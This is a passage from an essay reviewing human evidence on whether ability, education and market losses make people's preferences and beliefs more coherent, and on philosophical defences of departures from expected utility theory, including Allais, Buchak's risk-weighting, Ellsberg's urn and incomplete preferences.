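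The students come closer, because some of them stated a plan. In the second experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked students whether they would give up factory-farmed meat for at least a month, or eat it at most once a week if that proved too difficult. After the class, 32% of the larger purchases made by students who said they would contained meat, compared with 47% for the rest. Some of those meals may have fallen within the weekly allowance. The 24-hour pledge had no such allowance, and of the 248 students who reported taking it, 189 reported keeping it. The other 59 include some who admitted eating meat within the day and perhaps some who preferred not to answer. A student who broke the pledge may have changed their mind, forgotten, or given in to temptation, and only those who gave in clearly failed to do what they still wanted to do.

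## Are abler and better educated people more coherent?

Most studies of philosophers, economists and ethicists compare them with other highly educated people. If education and ability make people more coherent, such comparisons could easily fail to show it, just as a study of professional basketball players could fail to show the advantage of being tall. Studies that cover a wider range of people are more likely to detect any such effect, and they provide the strongest human evidence for the convergence claim.

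### Two shopping trips

Economists can test whether someone's choices fit any utility function at all, while assuming little about what the person wants. Suppose a shopper has $10 on Monday, when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday she again has $10, but apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for $8 and spent another $2 on extra fruit, but she chose Monday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for $8, again with $2 left for extra fruit, but she chose Tuesday's. If she always prefers more fruit to less, her first choice implies that she likes Monday's basket better and her second implies the opposite, so no utility function over fruit fits both choices.

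With more than two budgets, choices can contradict each other in a cycle, with basket A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices contains no such contradictions, some utility function fits all of them.

Few people pass this test perfectly, so Afriat also devised an index of how close they come. To calculate it, economists shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1. If we count only $8 of the shopper's $10 each day, the other day's basket would have left her nothing for extra fruit. Her choices then no longer conflict, so she scores 0.80.

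The test covers completeness and transitivity but not independence. A person can therefore score 1 and still show the Allais pattern.

### A test of 1,182 Dutch adults

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave a test of this kind to 1,182 members of a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, subjects divided points between two accounts, and points in one account generally cost more than points in the other. Each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 for each point in the winning account. A very cautious person would split the points equally every time, and a bold one would put them all in the cheaper account. Both strategies earn a perfect score, as do many in between.

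The average score was 0.881. After allowing for differences such as age, sex and income, Choi and colleagues found that people who had been to university or vocational college scored 2.6 percentage points higher than people with the least schooling. People with the highest household incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with the lowest, and people over 65 scored 5.1 points lower than those under 35. Consistency also went with wealth. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth than others with similar incomes and education. (The next section asks whether consistency helped them get it.)

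These results favour the convergence claim, and they come from a large sample of ordinary people choosing with real money. But the differences are small. The wealth estimates imply that scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the education gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The personal characteristics in the analysis together explain only about 7% of the variation in scores.

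The age gap is about twice as large as the education gap. Older people were less consistent, which counts against the idea that people's preferences gradually become more consistent with experience. But the survey compared different generations at one time, so it does not show that anyone became less consistent with age.

A high score also doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point in the first account in every round scores 1, even though that account is often the more expensive one. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay, there is no good reason to buy more points in the expensive one. When Choi and colleagues applied a stricter test that penalized such choices, the average score fell to 0.733 and the education gap grew to 6 points.

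### Does schooling make people more consistent?

People who go to university may have been more consistent before they enrolled. Two studies dealt with this problem by looking at cases where chance or a change in the law affected how much schooling people got, and their results differed.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, studied girls at 33 public secondary schools in Malawi. In randomly chosen classrooms, a programme paid a year's fees and a small stipend, together worth about $70 per girl. Four years later, the researchers tested the girls' decisions about money. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, girls who received the support in ninth grade scored 3.3 points higher on choices involving risk than ninth graders who did not. Changes in their preferences,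 cognitive ability and personality explained only about a third of the improvement.

The support had also made the ninth graders 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam. The researchers found no effect on tenth graders' schooling or decisions. The tenth graders had received money too, so the extra schooling explains the ninth graders' improvement better than the money alone does.

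Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, found that an extra year of compulsory schooling in England had no detectable effect on the quality of people's decisions. England raised its minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and they gave 25 paid choices about risk to 2,700 people born shortly before or after the cutoff. The reform did raise people's qualifications and incomes.

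The two results can be reconciled. According to IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?*, about a quarter of English and Welsh pupils left school at 15 before the reform, so the new law gave at most about that share an extra year. If those pupils had gained as much as the Malawian ninth graders, the average for everyone born after the cutoff would have risen by about 0.8 points, which a survey of 2,700 people could easily miss. The English subjects also took the test decades after leaving school, by which time any benefit may have faded. Schooling can probably make people somewhat more consistent, but the evidence comes largely from one group of girls in one experiment.

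### Biases that shrink with ability and biases that don't

In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These included framing, anchoring, the sunk-cost effect, and certainty effects such as the Allais pattern, in which people give extra weight to a sure thing.

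Abler people were better at avoiding some other biases, such as probability matching. Suppose a light is green 70% of the time and red 30%, at random, and you win a prize for each correct guess. Many people guess green about 70% of the time, so they are right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed green. Abler people were also better at avoiding belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk" is a valid argument with a false premise, but people often call it invalid because they know that whales don't walk.

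The lack of a correlation between intelligence and framing or anchoring effects is limited evidence against the convergence claim. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that these effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem. Such a person has no inconsistency to notice, however clever they are. The research also used university students, whose abilities vary less than the public's, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

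Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people with a wider range of ability. They used two tests of whether people ignore background frequencies, one of whether people rate a combination of events as likelier than one of the events alone, and a logic puzzle. After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and what the rationality tests had in common. The Dutch survey found a much weaker correlation, 0.19, between consistency and a three-question test of reflection. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in rationality unexplained, and these tests measured reasoning, not preferences.

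Stanovich and West have also used differences in ability to examine whether the standard answers are correct. They drew on Slovic and Tversky's argument that the better people understand a sound principle, the more willing they should be to accept it. If more able people give the standard answer more often, that is some evidence in its favour. On eight reasoning tasks, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were more likely to give the standard answer, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.5.

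But the method gave an awkward result for a problem about medical tests. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. It is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, one will be ill and test positive, and about 50 will be healthy and test positive. Students who answered above 90% had higher cognitive ability, on average, than those who answered below 10%. When Stanovich and West explained the standard solution, answers did not shift strongly toward it.

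Hardman (2001) replied in *The understanding/acceptance principle* that there was little evidence that this method could decide between rival standards of rationality. The method tends to overlook the possibility described in his subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it". The Ohio researchers' online study of independence may be an example, since its more reflective subjects were more willing to drop the axiom after breaking it.

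### How the best forecasters reason

In the early 2010s, thousands of volunteers predicted world events in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Each year, the organizers called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) asked whether these people were also better at making their judgments fit the laws of probability. This is coherence of beliefs, not of preferences, but a person needs both to maximize expected utility.

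One of their surveys included five problems that require people to update a probability in light of new evidence, much like the medical problem above. These are the shares of 67 superforecasters, 90 less accurate forecasters and 186 undergraduates who came within a percentage point of the right answer:

| Problem | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
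| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

These gaps are much larger than those in the Dutch survey. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as others who did. On the breast cancer problem, where the answer is about 8%, the superforecasters who got it wrong missed by an average of 44 percentage points. Superforecasters apparently knew or applied the right rule more often, but those who didn't were no better at guessing the answer.

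The wording also mattered a great deal. The HIV problem gives the number of people in each group, so the solver only has to notice that 10 of the 50 people who tested positive were infected. Undergraduates did slightly better on it than superforecasters did on the breast cancer problem, which gives percentages.

In another survey, Mellers and colleagues described a patient with an 80% chance of having one disease and asked whether to order a test whose result could not change the treatment. The test was correctly declined by 38% of undergraduates, compared with 71% of superforecasters and 63% of other forecasters. The difference between the two groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

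The superforecasters' advantage may come more from education, training and teamwork than from ability. About two thirds of them had postgraduate degrees, and some had studied probability or statistics. They had also worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes, while the other forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability.

### Fewer slips or better-ordered preferences?

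People can become more consistent by making fewer mistakes in choosing what they already know they want, or by working out which of their conflicting inclinations should prevail. Making fewer mistakes would not by itself support the convergence claim, which is about changing preferences.

Much of the evidence suggests that abler and better educated people make fewer slips. In the Dutch survey, the education gap more than doubled when the test penalized buying too much of the expensive account, which hardly anyone could want to do. Burgoyne and colleagues found that rationality was correlated (0.49) with attention control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist an automatic response. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that a test of reflection predicts bias even after allowing for other differences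 between people. They think this is because the test measures how readily people settle for the first answer that comes to mind.

Carelessness can't be the full explanation, though. Dutch subjects who took longer were not more consistent. For 624 of the Dutch subjects, researchers also estimated from another experiment how often they chose at random, and these estimates were only weakly related to consistency (a correlation of 0.18). Some people may also score well because they avoid a hard problem by following a simple rule, such as always splitting the points equally. Choi and colleagues point out that such choices may not reveal the person's true preferences.

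The conflict behind the Allais pattern is a better test of whether abler people have more unified preferences. If ability helped people resolve that conflict in favour of expected utility theory, abler people should show fewer certainty effects. Stanovich and West found no such relationship, at least among students.

Whether the benefits of ability level off at the top depends on the test. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 on the consistency index, well above the Dutch average, even though they faced 50 budgets instead of 25. The index has a maximum of 1, so the average could not rise much further, but 33 of the 93 participants still scored 0.95 or below. Superforecasters did clearly better than other forecasters on the probability problems, so the gains had not levelled off there, yet most superforecasters missed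 three of the five. Ability may not reduce order effects, since philosophers' answers to the boxcar cases shifted about as much as those of people who had never worked in a university.

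## Does incoherence cost people enough to make them drop it?

The Dutch households that chose more consistently were also wealthier, as we would expect if incoherence costs money. But careful people may both choose consistently and save more, so the survey does not show that consistency made anyone richer. Even if incoherence does cost people money, that alone would not make them coherent. They would also have to notice the losses and trace them to their own conflicting preferences rather than to bad luck.

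### Looking for the losses

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched the published research for losses caused by incoherence and found very few. They checked 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, and none described anyone being continually exploited. None of the 200 publications they found on independence of irrelevant alternatives showed that violating it had led to a loss. Among hundreds of experiments on framing, the only ones that showed anything like a loss were a few on negotiation, in which the number of deals business students reached could affect their grades. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for evidence, and received suggestions of ten studies. Only one seemed relevant, and its participants had placed imaginary bets.

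Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence may harm people even though there is little evidence that it does. Hardly anyone had measured the harm, perhaps because most researchers thought it was obvious. One experiment with more than 800 people found that those who violated expected utility theory and chose inconsistently over time earned more on average. But cautious people who follow the theory will accept lower average earnings in return for less risk. The experimenters allowed for this, though only as well as they could measure people's attitudes to risk.

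Arkes and colleagues also argue that sensible behaviour can require incoherence. One of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, is a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the extra apple changes his choice between an apple and nothing. Another example is an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when some places have more food and others have less danger from predators. Biologists calculated that an animal with moderate energy reserves can best promote its survival by choosing place A over B, B over C, and C over A.

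These examples are weaker than they look. The guest cares about manners, so taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes to him. The animal's choices of feeding place are circular, but they all help it stay alive, so a utility function over survival fits them. Neither the guest nor the animal loses anything by choosing this way, so neither has a reason to change.

### Economists and a cancer test

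Incoherent beliefs could still harm people by making them wrong more often. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested this on 133 men, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. The interviewer told each man that 2.5% of men in their fifties without symptoms have prostate cancer, and that 5% test positive on the PSA test, a blood test for the disease. The men then estimated the probability that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the probability that a man with cancer tests positive.

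Both answers depend on x, the share of men who have cancer and test positive. The first probability is x/0.05 and the second is x/0.025, so the first must be half the second. A man who answers 10% and 20% is therefore as consistent as one who gives the published figures, 34% and 68%. Berg and colleagues measured inconsistency by how far the ratio of the two answers was from one half. They measured accuracy with separate questions about an American man's lifetime chance of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (about 18%) and of dying from it (about 3%).

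Inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The 24 men whose answers were perfectly consistent were, if anything, less accurate than the rest, and they included the two least accurate men in the sample. Another 36 men put the chance of cancer after a positive test above 50%, which was impossible given the figures they had just heard.

The measure of consistency is narrow, though, because it checks only one relation between two answers. A man can get that relation right by arithmetic without knowing how many men die of prostate cancer. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.33 but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

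The survey did not measure losses directly either. Men with inconsistent beliefs were about as likely to have had the test as men with consistent ones. But whether having it was a mistake depends partly on how a man weighs the hope of early treatment against side effects such as incontinence. Only 46 of 128 men said they had weighed the pros and cons, while 58% of the sample said a doctor had influenced them. If people follow their doctors without consulting their own beliefs, inconsistencies in those beliefs will not cause losses that could lead people to notice them.

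### What happens when someone runs the pump

Some experimenters have caused real losses by exploiting preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In a well-known example, the safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

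Suppose someone prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. An experimenter can sell them the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer and with no bet to play.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through trades like these. According to Arkes and colleagues, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two trades, and from 55 to 1 after three in a group with no limit on trading. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In a 1985 experiment, however, reversals became 39% less costly on average but no less common.

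This is the best evidence that people will drop an inconsistency because it costs them money. The loss came within minutes of the choices that caused it, and it was hard to blame on anything else.

People also applied the lesson to other choices. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that people whom Chu and Chu had exploited avoided reversals on new bets. Cherry and colleagues found that people applied the lesson even to imaginary choices, such as those about seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money. Cherry and Shogren later found that merely teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects.

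If explaining the problem works as well as losing money, many people probably hadn't noticed it. But they may have learned something narrower than consistency. They mostly responded by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet, and they later valued other long shots less, even when there was no preference reversal to avoid.

### What ordinary markets teach

Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone except con artists openly runs a money pump. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people protect themselves from con artists mostly with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. These rules save people money without making their preferences more consistent.

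In ordinary markets, too, only some mistakes lose people money. Suppose a bidder values a lottery ticket at £3 but offers £5, in an auction where the winners pay a price set by someone else's bid. If the price is £6, the bidder doesn't buy, and if it is £2, they pay less than they think the ticket is worth. They overpay only if the price is between £3 and £5.

To test what people learn from markets like this, Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell two lottery tickets in auctions of six rounds each. One ticket gave an 81% chance of £4 and the other a 19% chance of £18. At first, the students asked more for a ticket than they would pay for it. This gap shrank with practice, and by the last round it was no longer statistically significant in the market prices. But preference reversals did not become rarer. Comparing the students' choices with their selling prices gives 59 reversals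 in the first round and 61 in the last, and using their buying prices instead gives 49 and 53.

Economists often explain the gap between selling and buying prices by the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In 2003 the economist John List found that the gap was smallest among the most experienced traders of sports cards. This may be because people who part easily with their cards trade more, but the auctions show that the gap can also shrink for the same people within an hour. Long experience does not remove every anomaly. In 2002 List reported that professional card dealers sometimes valued a bundle less when it contained more cards.

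Independence is a harder test, because many people stand by their violations of it. *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)* gives the choices of 52 people who played fifteen rounds of a problem related to Allais's. In each round they made two choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The second choice had the same prizes as the first, but all the chances of winning were reduced in the same proportion, so independence required choosing safe both times or risky both times. Half of the participants received feedback during the rounds.

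| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs, first five rounds | 47% | 63% |
| Inconsistent pairs, last five rounds | 28% | 67% |
| People fully consistent in first five rounds | 6 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| People fully consistent in last five rounds | 12 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

The two groups already differed in the first round, when 12 people in the feedback group and 18 in the other group were inconsistent. But only the feedback group improved, so repetition alone was apparently not enough to make people more consistent.

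It is less clear that these people discovered an inconsistency and removed it. People cannot learn from a win or a loss on one gamble that their two choices conflict. Most of the improvement came from people taking the risky gamble both times. They did this in 44 of the group's 130 pairs in the first five rounds and in 63 in the last five. They may have learned that risky gambles paid better on average, and become more consistent as a by-product.

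### The cost of checking everything

Before people can remove an inconsistency they have to find it, and a thorough search is expensive. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each of them. These 3,000 beliefs form 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take about 156 eight-hour days. (Arkes and colleagues put it at more than six years, which is an arithmetical slip.)

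Even checking every pair of beliefs would not be enough to find every inconsistency. Suppose someone believes that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cal, and Cal is taller than Ann. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but not all three. Twenty beliefs form only 190 pairs but more than a million groups of all sizes, and each additional belief doubles the number of groups. A computer that checked every group would have to be twice as fast to handle one more belief in the same time.

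There are better methods than checking every group, but they have limits too. Computer scientists have proved that the general problem is "NP-hard" for large networks of linked probabilities, which means that no known method is sure to stay fast as the network grows. Even finding approximate answers is NP-hard. Checking transitivity takes much less computation. Someone who has already compared every pair of options can check whether their preferences are circular in roughly as many steps as there are pairs. A capable agent might therefore remove its circular preferences long before it could make all its beliefs consistent with each other.

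### When better methods are less consistent

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between methods that keep them consistent and methods that give better results. Suppose someone is choosing between these cars:

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
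| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The simplest rule for choosing a car is to buy the cheapest. This never produces circular preferences, but it would make the buyer accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. A buyer who chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise, will usually make better purchases but can end up with circular preferences. Suppose car A is safer than B, and B is safer than C. A costs $600 more than B, and B costs $600 more than C. The buyer picks A over B and B over C, but picks C over A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

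The buyer could avoid the cycle by deciding how much safety is worth. At $500 a star, A is the best car, followed by C and then B. This ranking is consistent and sensible, but the buyer has to set an exchange rate between money and safety, and between every other pair of features that matter. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* acknowledges that using all the available information would prevent the cycle, but says this is often not feasible. The trade-off between accuracy and coherence should therefore be milder for an agent that needs less time and effort to think.

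Habits can create the same problem. A shopper carefully compares muesli and granola, chooses muesli, and buys it every week without reconsidering. The muesli boxes gradually shrink and their price rises. Eventually the shopper compares the two again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. Never reconsidering would have been more consistent, but the shopper would have kept buying the worse cereal.

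Such a trade-off seems to conflict with a mathematical result that incoherent beliefs are always less accurate than some coherent alternative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. A common way to score inaccuracy is to square the distance between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't) and add up the squares. Whether or not it rains, this person scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Changing both probabilities to 50% would lower their inaccuracy score to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case.

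But this result is about beliefs someone already has, and it ignores the effort of making them consistent. A method that takes in a lot of evidence and produces slightly inconsistent beliefs may still be more accurate than a consistent method that ignores most of the evidence. The result also doesn't imply that consistent people are more accurate than inconsistent ones. An economist with consistent beliefs about prostate cancer can be much less accurate than a colleague whose beliefs are slightly inconsistent.

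### Which inconsistencies are worth removing?

Suppose someone has a preference reversal and loses $2 each time another person exploits it, which happens once every five years. Over 40 years they will lose $16. If correcting the reversal takes an hour, and an hour of their time is worth $30, they should leave it alone. A trader who made the same mistake ten times a day would lose $5,000 in a year of 250 working days, and should correct it.

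This comparison assumes that people already know which inconsistency to correct. If each one took an hour to find and only one in a hundred ever cost anything, finding a costly one would take $3,000 worth of time on average. The trader would still come out ahead, but hardly anyone else would. Omohundro's condition that self-improvement must not be too expensive therefore rules out correcting many small inconsistencies, at least for people.

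People face the most pressure to drop an inconsistency when it comes up repeatedly, costs them money soon after the choice, and lets someone else profit. Preference reversals in the arbitrage experiments met these conditions, and people quickly abandoned them. The reversals persisted in the ordinary auctions, where nobody exploited them.

High stakes alone are not enough to make people drop incoherent preferences. A patient who chooses the wrong cancer treatment because of how a doctor worded the statistics may lose years of life. But she makes the choice only once, and she cannot learn from the result that the wording changed her choice.

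People are under little pressure to give up the Allais pattern for a different reason. Few ever face both of Allais's choices outside an experiment, and some people who are given both keep their answers even after reading Savage's argument.

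## Can a careful thinker have good reason to reject expected utility?

People who kept to the Allais pattern after reading Savage's argument may have been stubborn or confused. But if someone can understand the argument and still have a good reason for their choices, reflection need not lead to expected utility, however long it goes on. Philosophers and economists have defended three departures from it in particular: giving extra weight to risk, avoiding bets with unknown odds, and declining to rank options that are hard to compare.

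### Allais's rational man

Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows that Allais used his gambles to ask whether a rational man should follow expected utility theory. Economists now usually treat them as evidence about how people behave, but at the Paris conference in 1952, nearly everyone already accepted that the theory described real people badly. The economist Paul Samuelson, one of its main defenders there, had given it up as a description and kept it only as a standard.

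As Mongin reconstructs the argument, Allais first pointed out that axioms cannot settle whether a rational person can reject expected utility, because we can ask why a rational person should obey the axioms. He then proposed a minimal definition of rationality, under which a person ranks options in a consistent order, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a gamble with plainly worse chances. Someone can meet these conditions and still break independence. Defenders of the theory could reply that the definition was too weak, so Allais also proposed finding people whom everyone considers rational and seeing what they choose. He claimed that very prudent people who understand probability choose Gambles 1 and 4.

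Mongin finds two reasons for these choices in Allais's writings. One is the attraction of a guaranteed fortune, which Savage had felt too. The other is that the value of a chance depends on the other possible outcomes. An 11% chance of a fortune makes the fortune certain if the other 89% brings the same fortune, but leaves it unlikely if the other 89% brings nothing. Independence requires people to ignore that difference.

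Mongin thinks these are genuine reasons for the Allais pattern, but he doesn't think they make it a requirement of rationality. Caring a lot about certainty is more like a taste, which a consistent person can have or lack. Allais would have a stronger case if the people who chose this way were following general rules they were prepared to defend.

His own evidence did little to support his case. He put his questions mainly to decision theorists and to his students at an elite engineering school, and critics have mocked him for it, since passing exams doesn't make anyone rational. Even in this group, only 46% of the responses to the famous gambles went against expected utility theory. If the choices of such people define rationality, then it is rational either to follow the theory or to violate it in these gambles.

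### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has since turned this kind of caution into an exact rule. To see how it works, it helps to calculate ordinary expected utility in an unusual way. Start with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, add the improvement over the one below it, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. The total is the same as before. Buchak's rule changes only the chances, by applying a function r to each of them before multiplying. With three outcomes, from worst to best, a gamble scores:

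u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, because a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, while a certain improvement gets full weight.

In Allais's gambles, a person can win nothing, $1 million or $5 million, which we can assume have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

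| | Prospect | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

An expected utility maximizer with these utilities takes Gambles 2 and 4. The cautious person takes Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage did at lunch. For her, a gamble loses 0.0199 in value when the chance of winning something falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%.

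Buchak defends the rule by arguing that two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, yet disagree about whether a good chance of a better outcome is worth a small risk of a bad one. Expected utility theory allows only one answer, because it ranks gambles only by their average utility. But a person who gambles once gets one outcome, not the average, so she may reasonably care how bad the worst outcomes are.

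A good reply is that the option the rule favors depends on how people group their decisions. Suppose the cautious person can have 0.6 units of utility for certain or flip a coin for 2 units or nothing, and will get the same choice again tomorrow. One flip scores 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, so if she considers each day separately, she takes the sure thing twice, for a total of 1.2. But if she considers both days together, two flips give her a 75% chance of at least 2 units and a 25% chance of 4, which scores (0.75² × 2) + (0.25² × 2) = 1.25, so she does better by her own rule if she flips both times. With more flips, the average becomes more predictable, and her choices become more like those of an expected utility maximizer. Buchak's case is therefore strongest for large, rare decisions like Allais's and weak for small, everyday risks.

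### Ellsberg's urn

In Allais's gambles, everyone knows the odds. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asks what a reasonable person should do without knowing them. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and can win $100.

- First choice: bet on red, or bet on black.
- Second choice: bet on red or yellow, or bet on black or yellow.

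People very often choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. Both times they pick the bet whose odds they know exactly, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that P(red) > P(black). Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow.

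Ellsberg tried his examples on leading theorists and encouraged them to reconsider. Samuelson and the economist Gérard Debreu obeyed the axioms, or said they would. The economist Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", while others did so sadly but persistently. The statistician Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them, felt guilty, and went back to his analysis. Savage himself wanted to keep his offending choices, at least when Ellsberg last tested him. ("I have been reluctant to try him again," Ellsberg adds.)

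These were informal conversations, and Ellsberg doesn't say how many people answered each way. But his subjects could hardly have misunderstood the axioms, since several of them had helped to develop the theory. Savage had also shown he was willing to correct himself when he thought he had made a mistake.

Ellsberg argues that people care about the quality of their information as well as how likely it makes each outcome. He calls poor information ambiguous, and it can be poor because evidence is scarce, unreliable or conflicting. Someone may consider black and yellow equally likely but have very little confidence in that estimate. In a similar problem, people became somewhat less reluctant to bet on an urn with unknown contents after seeing a few balls from it, though most still preferred an urn with known contents.

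One objection is that avoiding ambiguity doesn't improve the chance of winning when both choices are considered together. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two bets will count. Someone who picked red and then black or yellow wins with probability (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2. If the share of black balls is b, someone who picked black and then red or yellow wins with probability (1/2 × b) + (1/2 × (1 − b)) = 1/2, whatever b is. A defender of Ellsberg can answer that real choices rarely come in such matched pairs. A patient choosing between a familiar drug and a new one, for example, has no second choice that would cancel out her ignorance about the new drug.

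### The egg and the album

Savage and Allais both assumed completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), describes someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and who prefers neither. If this person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would decide the matter, as it would between two identical pots of money. But many people would still prefer neither, so they were not indifferent, and their preferences violate completeness. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

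In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and they want to revise decision theory so that it can advise the people who have them. The standard view counts these people as irrational.

A sceptic might say that the person does prefer one of the treasures but has not yet worked out which. Adding a dollar to one of them would not settle the matter, since a dollar is tiny compared with the difference they are unsure about. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* allows for this by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so someone who has not yet compared the egg with the album may already have a preference. But the small-improvement argument is about people who have compared them carefully and still have no ranking. It is hard to see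 what fact about such a person could make it true that they prefer the egg without knowing it.

Chance makes incomplete preferences harder to defend. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and the left box also contains a dollar. If you could see inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. With the boxes closed, each gives you an equal chance of either treasure, and the left one also gives you a dollar. Turning down the dollar seems silly, yet taking it means preferring a box that you know you would not prefer if you could see inside. The argument for taking the dollar relies on a form of stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents another puzzle about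 incomplete preferences and uncertainty, asks whether it shows that rationality requires completeness, and develops a theory of how people with incomplete preferences could choose.

### Paying to avoid an offer

Gustafsson argues that all these departures are irrational because they too expose people to money pumps. In his pumps against people who violate independence, the victim pays a fee in advance, as in the dean's revised offers.

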